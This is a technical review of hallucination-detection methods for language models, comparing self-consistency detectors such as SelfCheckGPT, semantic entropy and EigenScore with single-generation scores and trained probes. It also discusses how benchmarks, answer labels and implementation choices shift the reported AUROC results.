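In the question-answering version, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another model answers them from the original passage and again from each sample. The score, adjusted for questions that are unanswerable from the text, rises with the share of answers that change.

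The n-gram version replaces the comparison model with word counts. It pools the samples and the original passage, estimates each token's probability from its frequency, and scores a sentence by the negative logarithm of its rarest token's probability. The passages averaged about 185 tokens, so the original and 20 samples hold roughly 3,900. A surname that occurs once in every passage scores 5.2, while one that occurs only once, in the original, scores 8.3. A correct but unusual synonym would also score 8.3. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a variant that reduces this problem by pooling the counts of words with nearly identical vector representations.

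The remaining version uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are by comparing the vectors of their words. It finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one under test, averages these similarities across the samples, and subtracts the average from 1.

Manakul and colleagues tested all five on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Human annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged as the threshold varies. Random guessing would score 0.730, the share of all sentences that are false. The last column gives the correlation across passages between the detector's average score and the annotators' average score.

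| Comparison | AUC-PR for false sentences | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 0.843 | 0.61 |
| Word counts | 0.856 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 0.925 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 0.934 | 0.78 |

The comparison method matters, since all five versions used the same samples. BERTScore probably does worst because it rates two sentences that differ only in a date as very similar. Manakul and colleagues consider NLI the most practical choice because it performs almost as well as prompting with much less computation.

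Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.86 for prompting and from 0.74 to 0.79 for NLI. The model's own samples were therefore a fairly good substitute for a reference text. This may not hold for newer models, since GPT-3 made errors in nearly three quarters of its sentences, and a more accurate model may make different kinds of errors.

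### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024. The method samples about ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy across the groups.

To form the groups, the algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if the two entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. The comparison includes the question because "Paris" doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris" by itself, but does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

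With p(c) as the probability of group c, the score is

SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

The standard version adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group, then rescales the totals so they sum to one. The discrete version needs only the text and uses the share of samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

Suppose ten samples are grouped by meaning into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Groups of 9 and 1 give 0.33 nats. For ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0 when all share one meaning to 2.30 nats when all have different meanings.

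Without grouping answers by meaning, a detector would count differences in wording as uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94, but the entropy of the two meanings is only 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues found that grouping raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. They labelled the answers by automatically comparing them with reference answers.

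Semantic entropy is reliable only if the samples are grouped correctly. In the BSkyB example, the entailment test put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups. If six of ten such samples give the full date and four give only the year, the semantic entropy is 0.67 when it should be 0. That is about twice the score of the 9 and 1 split, where one sample actually disagrees.

Errors in grouping answers can also hide a model's uncertainty. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about what encephalitis inflames, where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. If the samples were split evenly between the two, this mistake would reduce the entropy from 0.69 to 0.

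Such errors are a minority, at least for short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their entailment test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared models' whole groupings with human groupings on three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect. A general-purpose language model scored between 0.71 and 0.86 and an NLI model between 0.61 and 0.89, with neither consistently better.

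Semantic entropy is a score for a question, so every answer to it gets the same score. In the 9 and 1 split, the one answer that differs scores 0.33 like the other nine, although it is much more suspect. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this problem by testing a separate answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1, which is likely to belong to the largest group. SelfCheckGPT avoids the problem because it compares the sentence being tested with the samples.

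The two studies disagree somewhat on temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and reported that sampling details made little difference.

Long texts require extra steps because a model that rewrites a sentence of a biography may describe the person's family one time and profession the next, and this difference doesn't show whether either description is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the semantic entropy of the new answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions.

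### EigenScore

EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the grouping and measures how far the samples' hidden states spread. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, describe the calculation. The detector takes the hidden state of the last token in each of N sampled answers and computes the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the states vary from answer to answer. With λ_i as the eigenvalues of Σ, the score is

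EigenScore = (1/N) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/N) Σ_i log(λ_i + α)

Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one direction. The small constant α avoids taking the logarithm of zero when the answers don't vary along some direction. If the states vary along two directions, the log-determinant is about 0 when both eigenvalues are 1 and about −4.6 when both are 0.1. A high score means the states are widely spread, which suggests a hallucination.

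EigenScore measures the spread between answers, so it needs both repeated sampling and access to hidden states, which makes it awkward to classify. It is mathematically similar to the hidden score in LLM-Check, but that score measures the spread of the tokens within one answer.

The model's own hidden states may contribute little to EigenScore's performance. Gao and colleagues also computed EigenScore from the vectors of a separate, much smaller model that reads only the text of the answers. This version had a higher AUROC than the original in seven of eight combinations of two models and four question sets. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.742 versus 0.706. So EigenScore may mostly measure differences in meaning that are already visible in the text.

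On the same eight combinations, semantic entropy scored between 0.77 and 0.86, EigenScore between 0.65 and 0.80, and the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT between 0.61 and 0.75. GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them with references. Part of semantic entropy's lead may come from the grouping step, for which Gao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model far more capable of comparing meanings than the small models used for the other scores.

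### Pairwise agreement and its ceiling

Xue and colleagues found a common form for many of these methods. A detector samples m answers, a_1 to a_m, and an NLI model estimates how strongly each one entails each other one. The estimates form a matrix:

P_jk = E(a_j, a_k), with values from 0 to 1

The detector then reduces the matrix to one number. Semantic entropy rounds each entry to yes or no, uses the results to group the samples, and computes the entropy of the groups. Mean pairwise distance subtracts the average entry from 1. Other methods treat the matrix as a graph linked by entailments and compute a score from the graph's eigenvalues.

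If the similarity matrix has 1 for samples in the same group and 0 elsewhere, ten samples in groups of 5, 3 and 2 give 25 + 9 + 4 = 38 ones among 100 entries, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.62. For groups of 9 and 1, it is 0.18. Semantic entropy is also higher for the first grouping.

If every method starts from the same matrix, its contents limit what any of them can achieve. Xue and colleagues estimated this limit by training a small graph neural network to predict directly from the matrix whether an answer was a hallucination, using GPT-4's judgements as labels. They tested three language models on two question sets. In each setting, the best existing method came very close to the network's AUROC. The best method varied, but mean pairwise distance was consistently among the stronger ones.

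One reason for a ceiling is that the matrix records whether answers agree but not what they are. Ten identical answers give a matrix of ones whether the answers are right or wrong.

The ceiling in this study is an estimate from one network, and a better-trained network might give a higher one. It also applies only to ten samples and one NLI model, so a more accurate NLI model could raise it. Still, it suggests that new formulas for the same matrix are unlikely to help much.

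### Adding a second model

Xue and colleagues therefore added information from outside the matrix. A second language model, the verifier, also answers the question ten times, and the NLI model compares its answers with those of the model under test. The score is a weighted average of two mean pairwise distances:

score = (1 − λ) · distance within the tested model's answers + λ · distance between the two models' answers

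Suppose the tested model gives the same wrong date ten times and the verifier gives the right one ten times. The distance is 0 within the tested model's answers and 1 between the models. With λ = 0.5, adding the verifier raises the score from 0 to 0.5. The method can't help if both models repeat the same error, which is likely with misconceptions common in training text.

With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the verifier, AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third, averaged over the tested models. Even verifiers weaker than the tested model helped. These gains are large given how close existing methods already were to the ceiling for one model, but with a verifier, the method no longer relies purely on self-consistency.

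Checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter verifier adds about ten times the original computation. Xue and colleagues reduce this by using the verifier only when agreement among the tested model's own samples is in a middle range. They kept 95% of the gain while using the verifier on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set, and 70% of the gain while using it on 40% to 49%.

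The shortcut accepts answers with very high agreement without running the verifier, so the verifier does not check the repeated errors that a second model is best able to catch.

SAC³, an earlier method, also compares answers across models. It adds several rewordings of the question, which might expose an answer that depends on the original phrasing.

### The number of samples and the cost

Studies usually draw between 5 and 20 samples, and the gains from adding more shrink quickly. In SelfCheckGPT with prompting, going from 4 samples to 20 raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.76 to 0.78. Farquhar and colleagues say that about five samples are plenty for semantic entropy.

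A small set of samples can all agree by chance even when the model is uncertain. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, five samples will all contain that answer in 33% of cases (0.8⁵), and ten samples will in 11%.

Comparing the answers takes additional computation. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and each pair needs an entailment test in both directions. Semantic entropy usually needs fewer tests because it compares each new answer with only one member of each group. If all ten answers agree, it compares only nine pairs. Farquhar and colleagues estimate the total at roughly ten times the computation of a single answer.

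*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConFactCheck, which saves work by asking again only about the key facts in an answer. It turns each name or number into a question, which the language model answers at a low temperature. In the paper's example, the original answer is "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006." When the new answer gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, ConFactCheck flags the years as a mismatch. Facts that match must also pass a test of token probabilities, so the method combines both families of detection method.

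On one set of questions, ConFactCheck made 3.8 calls to the language model on average and took 9.5 seconds per question with Llama-3.1-8B. SelfCheckGPT with prompting took 13.4 seconds with 20 samples, and EigenScore took 4.9 seconds with 10 samples. The number of calls is therefore a poor predictor of running time, partly because the methods differ in how they compare answers.

The Decoding Memory Pipeline, by Gao and colleagues, reduces the computation needed to generate samples. Samples for one question often begin alike, as in "The capital of Brazil is Brasilia" and "The capital of Brazil is the city of Brasilia". The same preceding tokens give the same distribution for the next token, so the pipeline stores the logits from earlier samples and draws from them while a new sample matches a stored one. It runs the model again only when the wording diverges. Reusing logits this way doesn't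 change the distribution of the samples.

Two further steps do change it. When a stored token has a probability above 0.8, the pipeline reuses it instead of sampling. It also lowers the temperature for tokens that seem to contribute little to the answer, such as those that repeat the question. Both steps make the samples more alike, so they could in principle hide real disagreement.

Gao and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to three times, and measured between 1.9 and 2.8 times in their main tests. Most of the reduction in computation comes from the exact step. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, that step alone avoided running the model for 56.9% of tokens and left the average AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.702 compared with 0.701. All three steps together avoided 66.8%, with an AUROC of 0.697.

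Some losses are larger than the average across detectors. With Mistral-7B on the SQuAD question set, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC fell 5.0 points, from 0.651 to 0.601, although Gao and colleagues give 2.9 points as the largest drop. A user who can't accept such a loss could keep only the exact step, which would still more than halve the number of tokens the model has to compute on questions like those in TriviaQA.

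## Why is this distinction not yet standard?

Researchers mostly agree on how individual detectors work, but not on how to group them. For example, SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore all compare repeated samples, and Gao and colleagues treat all three as self-consistency methods. *OpenHalDet*, a June 2026 benchmark that runs 16 detectors on the same answers, puts each of the three in a different class. *HalluSAE* (2026) also separates them, but names the classes differently.

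| Work | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Self-consistency | Self-consistency | Self-consistency |
| *OpenHalDet* | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
| *HalluSAE* | Consistency | Uncertainty | Internal state |

### How recent papers divide the field

*OpenHalDet* classifies detectors by how much access they need. Black-box detectors need only text. Gray-box detectors also need probabilities, and white-box detectors need internal signals such as hidden states or attention maps. Users can therefore see which detectors will work with a model behind an online service. But verbalised confidence, which assesses a single answer, is in the same class as SelfCheckGPT, a sampling method. The benchmark separates single-answer methods from sampling methods only in subclasses of the black-box and gray-box classes.

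Cheng and colleagues classify detectors by the evidence they use, which can be consistency between outputs, the model's internal states, or the model's evaluation of its own answer. Their internal-state class includes both LLM-Check, which reads hidden states and attention, and perplexity, which needs only token probabilities. They leave out detectors that require training, such as SAPLMA, because they think these generalise poorly to new tasks.

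*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, divides detectors into output-based, external-knowledge-based and internal-representation-based classes. The output-based class contains both SelfCheckGPT and token probabilities, so it mixes self-consistency and inference-based detection.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) lists four families: self-consistency, semantic entropy, NLI-based detection and "LLM-as-judge", in which one language model assesses another's output. These families overlap, because semantic entropy compares repeated samples, as self-consistency does in Cherif's description, and usually groups them with an NLI model. Self-evaluation, one of the six methods Cherif tests, does not clearly fit any of the four, since the model judges its own output.

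Some of this variety comes from the papers' different purposes. A benchmark has to extract and store the signals each detector needs, so it is convenient to classify detectors by the access they require. Miyazato and colleagues propose a detector that combines many internal signals, so they naturally contrast these with everything visible in the output. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (September 2026) examines why errors happen. It divides detectors into uncertainty-, representation-, perturbation- and evidence-based methods, and argues that they observe different parts of the process that produces an answer. For example, perturbing keywords suits errors caused by a local distraction, while internal representations may work better when the interference is spread over several reasoning steps.

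### What "inference-based" can mean

None of these works contrasts "inference-based" with "self-consistency-based" detection. Three searches of a large preprint archive and one web search also found no paper that uses the two terms as a pair. A paper could still pair them in a passage that the searches didn't return, but the pairing is not common.

The term "self-consistency-based" is well established on its own. Alansari and Luqman use it as a section heading and divide the methods into answer-based ones, which repeat the question, and question-based ones, which paraphrase it. Xue and colleagues formally define a self-consistency detector as any function of the entailment matrix for one model's samples. Usage is sometimes looser. Gupta and colleagues include HaDes in a list of "self-check and self-consistency based" detectors, although HaDes flags tokens using features such as average word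 probability and part of speech, without comparing samples.

"Inference-based" is harder to establish as a term because "inference" already has several meanings in this literature. One is the time when a trained model runs. *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (2024) divides detection "during inference" into methods based on logits, stated confidence and consistency. In that sense, self-consistency is a kind of inference-based detection.

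"Inference" can also mean natural language inference (NLI). In Cherif's NLI-based family, a model checks whether a source passage or retrieved evidence entails the claims in an answer. These detectors rely on a separate text, so they belong to neither family as defined here.

"Inference-time" can also mean that a method requires no retraining. Cherif uses the term this way for methods that adjust token probabilities to reduce hallucinations. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) likewise uses it for corrections that leave a model's pre-trained parameters unchanged. This meaning is ambiguous for detectors, because a probe leaves the language model unchanged but the probe itself must be trained.

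SelfCheckGPT with NLI fits all three meanings of "inference-based" because it runs at inference time, uses an NLI model and needs no new training. Yet it is also a standard example of self-consistency. SAPLMA uses the hidden states of one text and is inference-based under the working definition, but it requires training and doesn't use NLI.

Lamba and colleagues' August 2026 survey complicates the distinction further, with a classification that almost reverses the working definition. They sort both the causes of hallucinations and the methods for detecting them by stage (data, training or inference). They put self-consistency under inference because disagreement between samples exposes unstable reasoning while the model is running. They put perplexity, entropy, hidden states and attention under training because, they reason, these signals reflect what the model learned at that stage.

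However, the survey isn't consistent about it. It lists token-level entropy under training and again under inference, as a measure of confidence. Lamba and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and that sorting studies into them takes some judgement. The overlap is hard to avoid, since every signal depends both on what the model learned and on the text it is processing. Stages don't separate detectors well, though they may be useful for classifying causes.

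### Detectors on the boundary

Both versions of semantic entropy require several samples, but only the standard version also requires their likelihoods. *OpenHalDet* lists the method as gray-box because it uses likelihoods, but its implementation switches to equal weights when they are missing. Suppose three of five samples give one answer and two give another. The semantic entropy is 0.67 with equal weights, but 0.33 if the likelihoods put 90% of the weight on the first answer. The two versions differ in score and required access, but they compare the same five samples.

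EigenScore causes more disagreement because it measures consistency using hidden states. Cheng and colleagues call INSIDE, the method that introduced EigenScore, "hybrid" when describing the detectors, but group EigenScore with consistency-based methods when discussing results. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) and *CausalGaze* (2026) also count it as consistency-based. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) lists it among consistency-based baselines and then describes it as "uncertainty-based". The formal definition from Xue and colleagues would exclude EigenScore, since the entailment matrix contains no hidden states.

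Cheng and colleagues also reclassify the prompting version of SelfCheckGPT from hybrid to self-evaluation. Like self-evaluation, this version prompts a language model for a judgement, but the model judges whether a sample supports a sentence, not whether the answer is correct.

A semantic entropy probe is trained on repeated samples but reads only one generation when in use. The version in *OpenHalDet* doesn't use repeated samples even for training. *OpenHalDet* lists the probe as supervised by semantic entropy, but its implementation details describe a classifier trained on whether answers were correct or hallucinated. That makes it an ordinary correctness probe, so its results don't test the original method.

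LN-Entropy (length-normalised entropy) needs several samples but never checks whether they agree. In *OpenHalDet*, the score for K samples with log-likelihoods ℓ_1 to ℓ_K is

LN-Entropy = −(1/K) Σ_k ℓ_k

If five samples each have a log-likelihood of −2, the method gives a score of 2 whether the answers are all the same or all different. It therefore meets neither working definition, because it uses more than one generation but doesn't measure agreement.

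LN-Entropy is a sampling method, but many of its benchmark results may have come from a single generation. When the samples' likelihoods are unavailable, the implementation uses the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so the two scores rank answers identically. With the language model Qwen3-8B, LN-Entropy and perplexity have exactly the same reported AUROC on 13 of the 17 datasets, including 0.7572 on TriviaQA, probably because the implementation used this fallback.

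### Two separate questions

Most of these disagreements come from mixing the question of how many generations a detector uses with the question of what access to the model it needs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) combines the two by defining black-box methods as those that compare several responses and white-box methods as those that use token probabilities, typically from one response. Semantic entropy is hard to place in this division. The paper classifies the discrete version as black-box but mentions in a footnote that token probabilities can replace the counts. EigenScore fits neither class because it needs both several responses and hidden states. The paper's "white-box" corresponds to "gray-box" in *OpenHalDet*, so "white-box" implies different access in the two papers.

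OpenHalDet lists the information each detector needs and, separately, whether it needs multiple samples. The table below sorts nine of its detectors by those requirements.

| Access needed | One generation | Several generations |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Verbalised confidence | SelfCheckGPT |
| Token probabilities or likelihoods | Perplexity, P(True) | Semantic entropy (standard version), LN-Entropy |
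| Hidden states | SAPLMA, semantic entropy probe | EigenScore |

Every cell contains at least one detector, so the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. The two questions are easy to confuse because their answers are correlated in practice. Seven of the eight white-box detectors in OpenHalDet use one generation, and two of the three black-box detectors use several.

The columns group detectors by the generations they need to score an answer, not counting generations used in training or extra queries about the answer. The semantic entropy probe is therefore inference-based, and EigenScore is self-consistency-based. The discrete version of semantic entropy would be in the text-only row, in the same column as the original. LN-Entropy belongs in the right-hand column because it needs multiple samples, though it is not strictly a self-consistency detector.

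### Is the two-way split worth keeping?

The main objection to the split is that it groups methods with very different requirements. Perplexity and SAPLMA are both inference-based, but SAPLMA, unlike perplexity, has to be trained and cannot work through an online service. Someone choosing a detector for a closed model would learn more from the classes in *OpenHalDet*.

The split can also make comparisons between the families misleading, because it doesn't show which detectors are supervised. Seven of the ten single-generation detectors in OpenHalDet require training or fitting, but none of the six that use several generations does. According to the implementation details, all seven use the benchmark's correctness labels, including two that the list describes as unsupervised. Of those two, MIND trains its classifier on the labels, and CCS uses them only to decide which end of its scale means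 "false". If inference-based detectors score higher on average, the cause may be the labels rather than any advantage in reading a single generation. Supervision isn't inherent to either family. Xue and colleagues, for example, built a supervised self-consistency detector by training a network on the agreement between samples.

The best argument for the split is that it shows what researchers have to rerun after a reasoning intervention, meaning any method that changes a model's intermediate steps, or the internal computation behind them, to change the answer. An inference-based detector needs the new answer and the signals from generating it, while a self-consistency detector needs the new answer and a new set of samples, all generated with the intervention in place. With ten samples per question, testing 1,000 questions takes 1,000 new generations for an inference-based detector and 11,000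 for a self-consistency detector.

Reusing the old samples would give meaningless results. In the bike trip problem, the model first answered 40, but the correct answer is 25. Suppose 14 of 20 samples generated before the intervention said 40 and six said 25, and the intervention changes the model's answer to 25. Compared with the old samples, the new answer gets a SelfCheckGPT score of 0.7 and looks suspicious, although it is correct. If 18 of 20 fresh samples say 25, the score is 0.1. Semantic entropy would be even less informative because it depends only on the samples. It would stay at 0.61 if calculated from the old ones, whatever the intervention did.

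Inference-based detectors can go wrong in a similar way. If an intervention alters the model's internal computation, running the new answer through the unaltered model won't reproduce the hidden states that led to it, so the detector has to read those states from the altered model.

After an intervention, perplexity can be computed directly from the new token probabilities, but a trained probe may stop working if the intervention has shifted the hidden states it learned from. Retraining a correctness probe requires new labelled answers, while a semantic entropy probe needs several new samples for every training question, even though it scores only a single generation when used.

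## Which family detects errors better?

Trained probes outperform other detectors in many direct comparisons, but much of their advantage comes from the training. Untrained detectors that use a single generation have no consistent advantage over those that compare samples. The results depend heavily on how researchers label the answers and implement each detector.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

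Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found one of the largest gaps. They trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, in answers several paragraphs long. To label the entities, they had the language model Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each one. They counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude classified it as unsupported or couldn't find enough information.

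Their linear probe scores each token from its hidden state and gives an entity the highest score among its tokens. The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the language model's weights, which improves detection but slightly changes the model's behaviour. The table shows AUROCs for two Llama models on TriviaQA and LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual answers.

| Detector | LongFact, 70B model | LongFact, 8B model | TriviaQA, 70B model | TriviaQA, 8B model |
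|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On long answers from the 70B model, the LoRA probe beat semantic entropy by 0.90 to 0.71. But perplexity and token entropy also use a single generation, and they did no better than semantic entropy, so the gap is between trained and untrained detectors rather than between the two families. The linear probe also loses its lead on some tests. With the 8B model, it scored below token entropy on TriviaQA, and on a set of maths problems it scored 0.845 to semantic entropy's 0.852.

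The probes may not be measuring the generating model's uncertainty. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check text written by another, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own text. Hidden states from rereading the text are evidently almost as useful for detecting errors as the hidden states that produced it. Probes on larger models also did better, which makes sense if probes draw on information stored in the model reading the text.

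Claude's labels contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test, Claude caught 80.6% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. An AUROC of 0.90 measures agreement with these labels.

With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones in the 70B model's long answers, while semantic entropy caught 39%. Obeso and colleagues still consider the probe too unreliable for production use. When they made the model decline to answer whenever the probe flagged a possible hallucination, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

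*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) reports that probes matched multi-sample methods on long answers while using up to 100 times less computation.

### The first token of a short answer

For short factual answers, a detector may need neither training nor samples. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, look only at the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and compute the entropy H. The confidence score is

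φ = 1 − H / log 100

φ is 0.85 if the model splits its probability equally between two tokens, and 0.50 if it splits it equally among ten. The idea is that the first token often commits the model to a particular name or date, so φ is lower when the model is split between "3 July" and "15 June". But if it is split between two people called John, φ may still be high because both names start with the same token.

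Gabriel and Wang compared φ with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded the answers against reference answers. The average AUROC was 0.820 for φ and 0.793 for semantic agreement, which required eleven generations per question, compared with one for φ.

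The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang say that φ matches semantic agreement rather than beating it. They didn't tune the sampling settings or test perplexity or P(True), so other scores that take little compute might do as well. φ and semantic agreement overlap a good deal, with an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over φ alone.

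### How labels change the winner

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) scored the same detectors against two sets of labels. The first set labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of its wording matches a reference answer, was below 0.3. For the second set, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, because a full sentence shares only a small part of its wording with a two-word reference. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

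With Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 under the ROUGE labels and 0.584 under GPT-4o-mini's. Janiak and colleagues call this a fall of 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure, and the fall from the starting value is 31%. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same answers, so perplexity was slightly ahead under the ROUGE labels and far behind under GPT-4o-mini's.

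With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over three question sets rose from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy, but fell from 0.763 to 0.686 for EigenScore. With Mistral-7B, EigenScore's average fell from 0.817 to 0.656. Under GPT-4o-mini's labels, semantic entropy had the best average for both models.

GPT-4o-mini's labels are probably closer to the truth than ROUGE's. On 200 answers, their agreement with human judgments was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE's. The selection exaggerates the difference, though, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included answers on which the two labelling methods disagreed.

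Better labels don't remove the effect of length, since wrong answers do tend to be longer. When the prompt included worked examples, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.67 with Llama and 0.69 with Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A detector that scores 0.70 on such questions may therefore add very little to a word count. Gabriel and Wang checked for this and found only a weak correlation between φ and length, from −0.11 to −0.25.

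Implementation matters as well. Three studies tested perplexity and semantic entropy on TriviaQA with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Study | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Obeso and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| OpenHalDet | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Semantic entropy's scores range from 0.71 to 0.91, a wider gap than most studies report between the two families. *OpenHalDet* used five samples, while Janiak and colleagues used ten, and it weighted each sample by the likelihood of its whole text. This weighting may explain part of its low score. If two samples disagree and their log-likelihoods differ by 5, the more likely one gets about 148 times the weight of the other, so the disagreement barely affects the score.

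### When a benchmark gives the answer away

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six datasets, as researchers commonly use them, put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. A detector can then succeed by using differences in wording. To check this, the paper tested a score based only on the similarity of the answer texts, which reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without access to a language model.

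They also built a probe, DRIFT, that reads how hidden states change between layers. It is unrelated to the DRIFT detector by Bhatnagar and colleagues. On HaluEval, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

*PARALLAX* covers 22 methods and 12 models, but it tests all the methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. It tests the other eleven models with three related probes and SelfCheckGPT with NLI, on two datasets. On one of these, HaluBench, SAPLMA averaged 0.88 over the twelve models and SelfCheckGPT 0.56. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of the flaw, and one of their figures shows a text-similarity score of about 0.50 for it, but their main results table gives 0.77. If the table is correct, wording alone could account for much of the probes' success.

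*PARALLAX* states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where answers have to be faithful to supplied documents. Its results table also contradicts this, giving 0.39 for a probe called PRISM and 0.78 for a method that draws ten samples and trains a probe on how much their hidden states vary. If the 0.78 is correct, the only method that clearly succeeded on RAGTruth used self-consistency.

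The same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to models repeating popular myths confidently, which makes the false answers vary less than the true ones. That is plausible, but a probe trained on labelled answers should have learned to reverse the signal. Neither figure is safe to rely on until the experiment is repeated.

*OpenHalDet* got much better results on RAGTruth than *PARALLAX* did. SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on four models, and MIND, another trained probe, reached 0.84 on Qwen3-14B. One likely reason is that *OpenHalDet* had each model write new answers, which GPT-4o-mini then labelled. *PARALLAX* used RAGTruth's existing answers and their human labels, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably reading text written by other models. Its hidden states would then contain little information about how the errors arose.

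Averaging hidden states over a whole answer could also make errors harder to detect. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the first token of a hallucinated passage in RAGTruth is far easier to detect than the later ones. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, however, because *OpenHalDet* averages hidden states by default and still detected many of the errors.

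### Results by task

*OpenHalDet* offers the broadest comparison, covering 17 datasets and using GPT-4o-mini's labels for all of them. The table gives AUROCs for six of its detectors, averaged here over Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The first three detectors score a single generation, the last three compare five samples, and only SAPLMA is trained.

| Task | SAPLMA | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
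|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| School maths | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
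| Tool use | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

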